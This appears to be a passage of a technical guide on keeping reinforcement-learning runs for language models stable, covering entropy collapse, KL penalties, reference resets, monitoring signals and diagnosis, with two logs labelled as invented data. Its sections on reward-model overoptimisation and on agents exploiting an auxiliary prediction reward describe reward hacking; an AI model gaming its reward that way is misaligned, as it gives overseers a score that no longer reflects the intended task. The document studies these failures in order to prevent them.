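Here η is the learning rate, π the probability of a response and A its advantage. Entropy falls when likely responses tend to have high advantages, and rises when unlikely ones do. During training of Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive and closely tracked the fall in entropy. It was largest on easy problems, where the model's most likely answers are usually right.

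A choice between two options has an entropy of 0.67 at 60/40 and 0.06 at 99/1. If that choice decides whether the answer is right, a group of eight rollouts provides no gradient when all eight have the same outcome, which happens about 2% of the time at 60/40 and 92% of the time at 99/1.

### The relation between entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics or programming, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. In every run, validation accuracy R and entropy H followed the curve

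R = −a · exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. Accuracy reaches its predicted ceiling, b − a, when entropy falls to zero. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.75, for example, accuracy is 20% at an entropy of 0.6, 42% at 0.1 and 45% at zero, so losing the last 0.1 of entropy raises accuracy by only three percentage points.

A curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models over the next 200 steps with an average error of about one percentage point. Three algorithms produced the same curve. The curve's constants also changed smoothly with model size, so researchers can estimate a large model's ceiling from smaller models in the same family.

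The fit does not prove that low entropy causes the plateau, because two quantities that both change quickly and then level off will often fit a simple curve. Taken literally, the equation implies that a model with higher entropy is less accurate, so a remedy for low entropy helps only if it raises the accuracy reached at a given entropy. Cui and colleagues caution that the relation may not be universal, because other groups saw different entropy patterns with other models or off-policy data.

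### Entropy bonuses and limits on a few tokens

An entropy bonus adds a multiple of the entropy to the training objective. In Cui and colleagues' tests, multipliers of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A multiplier of 0.005 kept entropy steady but did not improve accuracy over the other baselines. One likely reason is that the bonus rewards spreading probability over alternatives whether or not they are good.

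*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes an adaptive bonus that switches on and off to hold entropy near a target. The bonus reduced entropy collapse, but the target needed careful tuning. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a capped entropy term to each token's advantage and treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. This gives more credit to tokens where the model's entropy was high, without directly training the model to increase its entropy.

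Cui and colleagues' own two remedies act on very few tokens. For each token, both methods multiply the log-probability's deviation from its batch average by the advantage's deviation from its batch average. Clip-Cov randomly selects tokens with high products, amounting to 0.02% of all tokens, and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov keeps the tokens with the highest products in the update but penalises shifts in their probabilities away from the policy that sampled them. It applied this penalty to 0.2% of tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

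| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.1% | 45.2% |
| GRPO with DAPO's higher upper clipping bound | 39.8% | 46.5% |
| Clip-Cov | 41.7% | 50.6% |
| KL-Cov | 41.1% | 51.6% |

*Plain averages of the published scores on seven mathematics tests. The paper's own averages differ by up to 1.3 points.*

The higher clipping bound helped early in training, but accuracy later levelled off and declined. KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as the level where it plateaued under GRPO.

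Such a small share of tokens can matter because the positive and negative contributions to the covariance almost cancel. At the first step for the smaller model, the average product was 0.003 over all tokens and 3.1 over the top 0.2%. That top 0.2% therefore contributed about 0.006 to the overall average, twice the total, while the other tokens together had a slightly negative effect. *Taming Extreme Tokens* (2026) found a similar concentration in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The top half of all tokens contributed 0.076, so extreme tokens are not the main source of the pressure.

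Verma tried several fixes on a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30. The first attempts made entropy explode instead, and raising the upper clipping bound was not enough. Clip-Cov worked better, shrinking the swings in entropy but not eliminating them.

### Dropping prompts on which all responses agree

DAPO's dynamic sampling replaces prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong. In NVIDIA's tests, validation scores improved faster with dynamic sampling. But if it discards 60% of prompts, it must generate responses for 2.5 times as many prompts to fill a batch as it would without filtering.

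Dynamic sampling does not stop the loss of entropy. Cui and colleagues also dropped unanimous prompts in their baseline runs, and entropy still fell to nearly zero. The remaining prompts provide a gradient, but it still favours responses that are already likely.

### The disagreement over the KL penalty

A KL penalty discourages the model from abandoning responses that the reference model would give, which slows the loss of variety. In NVIDIA's tests, the penalty reduced entropy collapse with a multiplier β of only 0.0001. Sampling at a higher temperature only delayed the collapse.

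Experiments disagree on whether the penalty is worth having:

- *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without a penalty and that a β of 0.0001 prevented this.
- Cui and colleagues found that a penalty stabilised entropy but reduced accuracy.
- Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, found that removing it raised success rates and prolonged stable training in agents that act over several turns.
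- Khatri and colleagues omitted it, and their longest run still lasted 7,400 steps.

NVIDIA argues that dropping the penalty suits base models, which must change a great deal to learn long reasoning, while its own starting model already reasoned well and so had more existing ability to lose. This is plausible but incomplete, because the agents in *RAGEN* started from instruction-tuned models and still did better without the penalty. The recipes also differed in the size of β and in their other safeguards. A developer can settle the question for a particular run by training from the same checkpoint with β at zero and at 0.0001 and comparing held-out accuracy.

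### Resetting the reference model

As the trained model improves, it moves further from a fixed reference model. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this divergence eventually dominates the objective, and training stalls after a few hundred steps. NVIDIA's prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL) therefore replaces the reference from time to time with a recent copy of the trained model.

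With a penalty of strength β, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), where r is the reward. If that policy becomes the new reference, the next optimum is proportional to π_ref · exp(2r/β), the same policy the original reference would give with a penalty of strength β/2. Each reset therefore lets the policy move further from the starting model, while the penalty still limits how far it moves from the latest reference.

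*Scaling Up RL* applied resets to a 1.5-billion-parameter model over eight successive runs, using about 136,000 problems from mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. When the first run continued unchanged, the model's score on a programming test dropped sharply. Validation scores improved again after a reset of the reference model and the optimiser's stored state. The final model gained 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles, although part of the puzzle gain came from learning the required answer format.

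These runs don't show the effect of the new reference alone, because every reset also cleared the optimiser's state, and later runs changed the training data, the rewards and the number of rollouts. A reset can also make damage permanent if the model has already deteriorated when it is copied, so the new reference should be a checkpoint that still scores well on held-out problems.

### Over-optimising a learned reward model

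The KL penalty became common in training on human preferences, where a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which responses people prefer. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when a language model optimises such a network too far in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

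gold score = d · (α − β · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty's strength). Larger reward models trained on more data postponed the decline. In their setup, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, so it worked much like stopping early.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) suggests that resetting the reference works better than weakening the penalty. It compared resets with a penalty that shrank to β/2, β/3 and so on in successive rounds. By the formula above, both have the same optimum if each round is fully optimised. The shrinking penalty beat a constant one, but resets did better still. The paper's explanation is that a recent reference keeps the policy where the reward model has been reliable,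 whereas a weak penalty for leaving the original model does not. Training for more steps between resets also gave a better gold score for a given divergence, but took more compute.

### Collapse under rewards for brevity

An accurate answer checker does not protect a run if the developer adds another reward that is easier to earn. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* tested rewards for short answers by training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics for 1,200 steps, with 16 responses per problem. A correct answer of ℓ tokens earned 1 + 0.3 × (1 − ℓ/8,192). Some runs also applied a length term with weight β to wrong answers.

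| Run | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| β = 0, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| β = 0, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| β = 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| β = 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| β = 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

All eight runs with a continuous length term on wrong answers collapsed, including runs with previously published reward designs. Runs with penalties that applied only beyond a fixed threshold remained stable. Leaving wrong answers out of the length reward (β = 0) did not guarantee stability, since one of the two runs with this setting failed.

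GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps explain why a weight of 0.01 did as much harm as 0.10. If every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only because of length. Two wrong answers of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens differ in reward by about 0.001 with the smaller weight and 0.012 with the larger one, but in a group of two, the division turns both differences into advantages of +1 and −1, as far apart as those of a right and a wrong answer. The division also prevents these advantages from growing without limit as lengths converge, contrary to the paper's description. The same amplification occurs when every answer is correct and only the brevity bonus differs, which could explain the failure with β = 0.

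The direction of the length term is less clear. The published formula for the runs with β of 0.01 to 0.10 penalises short wrong answers most, but the paper's explanation depends on long ones being penalised most. If the software followed the formula, the brevity bonus for correct answers may have caused those collapses too. Another run penalised longer answers, right or wrong, and ended at 68.0% accuracy with 561 tokens.

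The proposed remedy, ACOER, rewards brevity only in correct answers. It compares each answer's length with the running average for recent correct answers and reduces the bonus when accuracy falls. It reached 88.4% accuracy with 2,134 tokens, but this is weak evidence of stability because it comes from one run, and the simpler method succeeded once and failed once. Rewarding accuracy alone also shortened responses, to 4,091 tokens, with no loss of accuracy.

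### Repetitive reasoning in agents

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models on four tasks: choosing between two gambles, pushing boxes in the puzzle Sokoban, crossing a slippery grid called Frozen Lake, and shopping on a simulated website. On the gambling and Sokoban tasks, success rose and then collapsed as the models replaced varied reasoning with fixed phrases. The researchers call this the Echo Trap.

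The spread of rewards often shrank before performance fell. In one Frozen Lake run, the spread dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. Training only on the prompts with the most varied rewards helped. Keeping 75% of the rollouts extended stable training on Frozen Lake from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping 50% prevented the collapse.

The written reasoning also shrank from 307 to 90 tokens on Sokoban over 200 steps. This may not have hurt much, since a model trained without written reasoning solved 20.7% of Sokoban puzzles, compared with 21.5% for one trained with it. The reward depended mainly on the outcome, so it did little to encourage written reasoning.

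Entropy can miss the loss of useful reasoning altogether. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, divide the total variety of the reasoning Z into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z | X) is the variety among responses to one prompt X, which ordinary entropy measures. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning depends on the prompt. If two prompts each have their own two equally likely responses, both quantities equal 0.69. If both prompts share the same two responses, H(Z | X) is still 0.69 but I(X; Z) is zero, a case *RAGEN-2* calls template collapse.

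To detect it, a program calculates the probability of each piece of reasoning given every prompt in the batch, then checks whether that probability is highest for the prompt that produced the reasoning. The best version of this measure had a modest rank correlation with task success (+0.39), while entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. The measure also declined before task performance did.

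*RAGEN-2* attributes template collapse to KL penalties and entropy bonuses. Their gradients are about equally strong on every prompt, while the gradient from the task reward weakens when a prompt's responses earn similar rewards. The remedy is to train only on the prompts that account for most of the total reward variance, typically 90%. With PPO and a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised the best Sokoban success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% and the average over four tasks by 6.9 points. With GRPO, the average gain was 3.7 points.

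Filtering works poorly when all prompts have similar reward variance, because it then discards useful data. In one Frozen Lake experiment of this kind, it reduced success by five points. Filtering also stops helping when most of the reward variance comes from chance events in the environment. In GRPO runs with neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus, a prompt whose responses all receive the same reward has no effect on the update, so the proposed mechanism cannot explain failures in those runs.

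### When low entropy is harmless

Low entropy is harmless if the model's confident answers are correct and the developer does not plan to train it further on the same problems. Results on held-out problems suggest that the low entropy is harmless if accuracy is still rising or has levelled off at a satisfactory value, and the chance of at least one success in many attempts has not fallen. If that chance has fallen, the model has lost solutions it could once find.

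Low entropy is a warning when accuracy stalls early or confidence no longer matches accuracy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the runs with the most severe entropy collapse also had the worst calibration. The collapse may be caused by a fault elsewhere in the training system. When Dong and colleagues corrected for the mismatch between sampler and trainer in a 30-billion-parameter model, entropy fell more slowly and validation accuracy improved. An entropy bonus in that run could have kept entropy up without fixing the mismatch.

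Raising entropy does not always improve learning. When NVIDIA's researchers tightened the lower clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.1, entropy rose but the model learned less, because the tighter limit also kept bad responses from losing probability.

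## Watching a run, finding the cause of trouble and stopping in time

A single measurement, such as entropy, is rarely enough to identify the cause of trouble. Logging ten measurements usually narrows the search, because wrong labels, oversized updates and numerical mismatch affect different combinations of them.

### What to log

| Measurement | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | How well the model earns the reward it is given | Wrong labels and weak checkers |
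| Held-out accuracy | True performance | Small declines, if the test is small |
| Vote share | How close the rollouts are to unanimity | Whether the winning answer is right |
| Pseudo-label accuracy on a small labelled set | Wrong majority answers | Errors too rare to appear in the sample |
| Entropy | Loss of variety, or a slide into random text | Varied responses that ignore the prompt |
| KL from the reference model | How far the model has moved | Whether the movement helps |
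| Sampler–trainer KL | Average mismatch | A few extreme tokens |
| Largest token mismatch | Extreme tokens | Widespread small errors |
| Gradient norm (the size of the update's gradient) | Sudden instability | Slow drift and wrong labels |
| Response length | Padding, and greater exposure to mismatch | Whether the extra text is useful |

Only held-out accuracy and pseudo-label accuracy are measured against true answers, so a run without a verifier needs both. A small test set can still mislead. Verma describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500. Verma also describes a failure caused by formatting prompts differently in training and testing, which shows up as a high rate of format errors in the test and none in training.

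A low, steady KL from the reference model can look like stability when the model is hardly learning. *Closing the Loop* (2026) trained language models that pass their internal state through the same layers several times. In a successful run on GSM8K, the KL grew from 0.013 to 0.084 and the gradient norm stayed near 0.6. In a run on MATH, the KL reached only 0.003 and the gradient norm stayed near 0.1. Four more runs with a learning rate of 0.000001 barely changed the model. At the same learning rate, Shafayat and colleagues' model changed enough to collapse, so earlier runs of the same model are a better guide than a fixed threshold.

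A KL threshold also depends on whether the KL is summed over a response or averaged per token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends cutting the learning rate tenfold if the KL exceeds 15 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Summed over a 1,000-token response, 15 nats is only 0.015 per token. If 15 nats were the average per token, the run would have failed long before reaching it.

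Averages can also hide large differences on a few tokens. If one token in 10,000 has a probability of 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in the other, it adds only 0.0007 to the average absolute log-ratio. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a similar problem in tool-using agents, but between the trained model and its reference. In small experiments, the 95th percentile of the token log-ratios grew steadily in text that followed a tool call, while average loss, reward, entropy and KL stayed stable. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth. Developers of such agents should therefore log percentiles separately for text before and after tool calls. A percentile is also steadier than a maximum, which tends to rise just because responses get longer.

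### Which signals come first

When Dong and colleagues deliberately distorted the token weights, the sampler–trainer mismatch rose visibly while entropy and gradient norm still looked normal. All three were abnormal by the time training collapsed. The mismatch was a later warning sign in *Beyond Precision*, where it began to rise sharply at about step 300, just as validation accuracy fell. Response length had roughly tripled almost 200 steps earlier.

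Responses can grow longer in a healthy run because the problems are getting harder. In *PopuLoRA* (2026), a population of models wrote problems for one another. As these problems became harder and needed longer solutions, the responses grew to about three times the length of those from a single model that set its own problems. Gradient norm and entropy stayed in their usual range. The single model's responses had shortened because it had settled on trivial problems.

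Combining several signals reduces false alarms. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents on simulated household tasks, with a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnified this reward whenever every attempt in a group failed. The agents learned to stay where nothing surprising happened, and task success fell to zero. Wang's warning rule raised an alarm only when entropy had declined, predictions were at least 95% accurate, and episodes lasted at least 95% of the time limit. On three collapses that were not used to set the thresholds, the alarm came 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance. The rule raised at most one false alarm in 11 healthy runs.

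The rule is specific to this failure and would have missed another collapse in the same series, which did not lengthen the episodes. Entropy rose again after the agents had collapsed, so a rise in entropy does not prove that a run has recovered.

### Stopping a majority-vote run at its peak

The Model Collapse Step can rule out unsuitable models before a long majority-vote run begins, but a suitable model can still collapse later. Shafayat and colleagues therefore held out 1% of the DAPO collection, about 174 problems, and used the true answers to those problems to choose when to stop. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all the test sets, so the best checkpoint on the held-out problems was also close to the best on the other sets.

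This safeguard is easy to add, since the labels are never used in training. With one answer per problem, the standard error on 174 problems is about 3.5 percentage points at 30% accuracy. Eight answers per problem reduce the sampling error to less than 1.4 points, which is small enough to detect the large fall in accuracy that follows an SRT peak. Picking the highest of many noisy measurements slightly overstates accuracy, so the final figure should come from a different test set. Early stopping can keep the model from the peak, but it doesn't raise the accuracy reached there.

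### Lowering the learning rate after responses lengthen

*Beyond Precision* uses the sudden growth in response length to decide when to start lowering the learning rate. The experiments trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on about 13,000 DAPO problems with verified rewards. Each step used 64 problems with 16 responses each, and there was only one update per batch, so the responses always came from the current model. Average response length rose from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100.

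The schedule starts with a learning rate of 0.000001 and halves it at a fixed interval until it reaches 10% of the initial value. The recommended interval is 1.8 times the step number at which length surged. With an interval of 204 steps, the rate falls to 50% at step 204, 25% at step 408, 12.5% at step 612 and the 10% floor at step 816.

| Model | Length surge | Halving interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
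| Qwen3-4B-Base | Step 110 | 125 steps | Stable |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Step 110 | 204 steps | Stable, slightly better |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Step 110 | 250 steps | Collapsed, but later |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Step 90 | 100 steps | Little loss compared with 160 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Step 90 | 160 steps | Best |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Step 90 | 204 steps | Accuracy on AIME 2024 declined |

A lower learning rate helps because progress shrinks in proportion to the rate η, while the damage from random gradient noise shrinks with η². If an update gains 10 units from the true gradient and loses 12 to noise, halving the rate leaves a gain of 5 and a loss of 3, so the update becomes useful again. The damage from a consistent bias in the gradient shrinks only in proportion to η, as progress does, so a lower rate delays it without removing it.

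The schedule also stabilised a run with masked importance sampling that collapsed without the schedule. Truncated importance sampling prevented collapse by itself, and adding the schedule improved accuracy further. Switching to FP16 alone did not prevent collapse, although other groups have reported better results with it. FP16 with the schedule was stable.

The evidence for the number 1.8 is limited because it comes from two models in one family on one task, and the intervals were compared after the surges were known. Starting too late did a lot of harm in these runs and starting too early did little, so the shorter interval is the safer choice for a developer who is unsure.

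### Cheaper ways to provoke a failure

Wang and colleagues, who catalogued failures on Huawei's hardware, shrink mixture-of-experts models into smaller proxies to reproduce faults with less compute. They group experts that have similar router weights, tend to be active together and receive similar inputs, then keep only the most frequently used expert in each group. The rest of the model is unchanged.

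| Model | Experts per layer | Processors | Processor-hours per step | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 16 | 0.573 | 93.5% |
| Its proxy | 48 | 8 | 0.255 | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 256 | 512 | 426.7 | 95.0% |
| Its proxy | 16 | 64 | 12.8 | 58.5% |

The researchers then deliberately introduced two faults. One reduced the precision of a scaling factor in the sampler's probability calculation, and the other stopped the trainer from updating the model. The proxy's measurements moved in the same direction as the full model's, but by different amounts.

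The 33-fold saving was for DeepSeek-V3.2, but the precision test used the 48-expert Qwen proxy, which saves only 55%. Both faults are software errors that take effect immediately, so the tests don't show that a proxy would reproduce a collapse that develops over thousands of steps. A proxy that has lost half its accuracy may also fail for reasons that don't apply to the full model. Proxies are most useful for checking software before a large run.

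Another approach is to disturb a healthy run and see whether it recovers. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) multiplied the learning rate by ten for ten steps, 30% of the way through training. Before this spike, PPO, SAC and TD3 had performed about equally well on a simulated running robot. Afterwards, PPO collapsed permanently, while SAC and TD3, which learn from stored experience, kept improving. The researchers counted a run as collapsed if performance fell more than two standard deviations below its earlier level and stayed there for 100 steps.

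The language-model experiments covered only the pretraining of small GPT-2 models, not reinforcement learning. A developer could still compare two training recipes by applying the same spike to both at the same point in training. The timing matters because the runs often recovered from early disturbances but rarely from late ones. The comparison would test tolerance of large updates but not of wrong labels.

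### Finding the cause

The following procedure starts with the checks that need no further training:

1. **Check held-out accuracy.** Test the suspect checkpoint and an earlier one on the same problems, with several answers per problem and the prompt format used in training. If accuracy has not fallen, the alarming measurement may be harmless.
2. **Relabel a sample with true answers.** Take about 200 recent training prompts and compare the rewards the responses received with the rewards they deserved. Repeat this for an early batch. A growing share of wrong rewards points to the labels or the checker.
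3. **Rerun on fresh samples.** Restart from a checkpoint saved before the decline, make one update per batch and send the new weights to the sampler every time. If the decline disappears, stale samples were probably responsible.
4. **Match the precision of the sampler and the trainer.** If the rerun still fails, repeat it with the same number format in both programs, or with identical arithmetic if the software allows it.
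5. **Vary one remedy at a time.** Start every comparison from the same checkpoint, with the same prompts and number of steps.

Checking the labels comes before looking for numerical faults, because a trainer with more accurate arithmetic learns wrong answers just as readily. The next step is to test with fresh samples before matching numerical precision. Once the samples are no longer stale, the precision mismatch is the main remaining difference between the policy that generates them and the policy being trained.

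The next table adds more specific checks, drawing on the failure catalogues by Verma and by Wang and colleagues, and on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. The row on rising entropy comes from *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which argues that when most responses fail, training mainly pushes probability away from errors, and that this probability spreads over the vocabulary instead of moving to good answers. The paper calls this "entropy collapse" even though entropy rises, so the term can mean opposite things in different papers.

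| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share rises, held-out accuracy falls | Wrong majority answers | Relabel a sample, and look for one answer winning on unrelated prompts |
| Verified reward rises, held-out accuracy falls | A weak checker, or different prompt formats | Read accepted responses, and evaluate with the training format |
| Reward and accuracy fall, sampler–trainer KL rises | Numerical mismatch | Rerun with a matched sampler |
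| Reward and accuracy fall, sampler–trainer KL stays flat | Stale samples or too high a learning rate | Rerun with one update per batch, then with half the learning rate |
| Gradient norm near a million on the first step | A wrong setting, such as GRPO's clipping bounds in GSPO | Compare the settings with the published ones |
| Reward, KL and gradient norm all barely move | Tiny updates, or groups with no difference in reward | Count mixed groups, then raise the learning rate |
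| Length grows, accuracy stays flat | A loss or reward that favours long answers | Track tokens per correct answer, and change how the loss averages tokens |
| Entropy rises, reward falls on hard tasks | Mostly failed responses | Measure the success rate per group, and try easier prompts |
| An agent repeats tool output | Training on text that the tools wrote | Check which tokens enter the loss |

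### Two invented logs

The first log is invented but follows the pattern that Shafayat and colleagues observed. A model trains on its own majority-vote answers. The developer tests it on 300 labelled problems outside the training set, sampling eight answers to each, and also checks how often the majority answer is right.

| Step | Vote share | Held-out accuracy | Majority answers correct | Entropy | KL from reference | Sampler–trainer KL | Gradient norm |
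|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 41% | 62% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.0006 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.68 | 48% | 64% | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.0006 | 0.27 |
| 400 | 0.79 | 52% | 63% | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.0007 | 0.22 |
| 500 | 0.86 | 48% | 54% | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.0007 | 0.21 |
| 600 | 0.97 | 22% | 23% | 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.0010 | 0.18 |

*Invented data.*

Up to step 400, accuracy rises while the share of correct majority answers hardly changes, so most of the gain is sharpening. By step 500, the model's majority answer is wrong on a net 27 more problems, and accuracy has fallen four points, well beyond the sampling error of about 1.4 points for a difference between two checkpoints. The training reward is still rising, and the gradient norm and the sampler–trainer KL look normal, so more precise arithmetic or smaller updates would not fix this run. The developer should return to step 400 and either stop there or change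 the source of the labels, because the same recipe would probably fail again.

In the second invented log, an exact checker supplies the rewards.

| Step | Verified reward | Held-out accuracy | Sampler–trainer KL | Largest token ratio | Gradient norm | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 45% | 0.0006 | 2 | 0.25 | 1,100 |
| 150 | 0.52 | 49% | 0.0008 | 3 | 0.26 | 3,200 |
| 250 | 0.57 | 53% | 0.0021 | 12 | 0.33 | 3,500 |
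| 300 | 0.56 | 52% | 0.0070 | 90 | 1.4 | 3,600 |
| 320 | 0.31 | 29% | 0.0450 | 2,000 | 18 | 3,900 |

*Invented data.*

Reward and accuracy fall together here, which makes reward hacking unlikely. The mismatch more than doubles between steps 150 and 250, while accuracy is still improving. The developer could restart from step 150 with one update per batch. If that fails, the developer could restart from there again with matched arithmetic. Halving the learning rate might also keep the run stable, but it would not identify the cause, because smaller updates reduce both staleness and mismatch.

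### Rolling back or restarting

The developer should roll back to a checkpoint saved before the first abnormal measurement, which may be well before the reward fell. In the second log, that checkpoint is step 150, even though step 250 has higher accuracy. The developer should also restore the optimiser's state from the same checkpoint, because its running averages would otherwise still include the bad gradients.

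Continuing a collapsed run rarely works. Wang tried training for 120 more steps, gradually removing the extra reward, and, 70 steps after the collapse, removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation. None of these restored any success. Removing the division from the start prevented collapse, as did withdrawing the extra reward early enough.

The one exception among Wang's larger models was an 8-billion-parameter agent that scored zero on three consecutive tests, then recovered without intervention and ended at 72.4%. A brief fall in an early, noisy phase is therefore a reason to save a copy before rolling back, but not to wait indefinitely.

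Restarting from the original model is better than returning to a checkpoint when the fault was present from the first step, as with a wrong prompt format or a loss that includes tool output. It is also the only choice if no healthy checkpoint survives. Verma recommends keeping only the two latest checkpoints on the training disk, after a run that saved checkpoints without limit filled its disk and crashed at about step 80. If a run saves every 50 steps, two checkpoints go back less than 100 steps, which is too few for a fault that develops over 200. Older checkpoints, including the best one so far, should be moved to cheaper storage.

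### How many seeds a claim of stability needs

The 8-billion-parameter agent that recovered came from one of three runs that used the same recipe and differed only in their random seeds. The recipe taught the model to predict observations through a supervised loss instead of a reward. One of the other runs collapsed by step 20 and never recovered. The third reached 71.9% and then fell to zero at about step 85, so it would have looked like a success if the test had ended at step 80.

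If each run collapses with probability p, the chance that none of n runs collapses is (1 − p)^n. The table gives the highest p at which this chance is still 5%.

| Runs without a collapse | Collapse rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 3 | Up to 63% |
| 5 | Up to 45% |
| 10 | Up to 26% |
| 30 | Up to 9.5% |

Three stable runs are weak evidence that a recipe is reliable. Showing that it fails less than 10% of the time takes about 30 stable runs. Showing that a remedy helps is easier when the untreated run nearly always collapses. If three untreated runs collapse and three treated ones survive, chance alone would produce that split one time in 20. With four of each, it would do so one time in 70. Four seeds per method is a reasonable minimum for this comparison, provided the treated runs continue well past the step at which the last untreated run collapsed.
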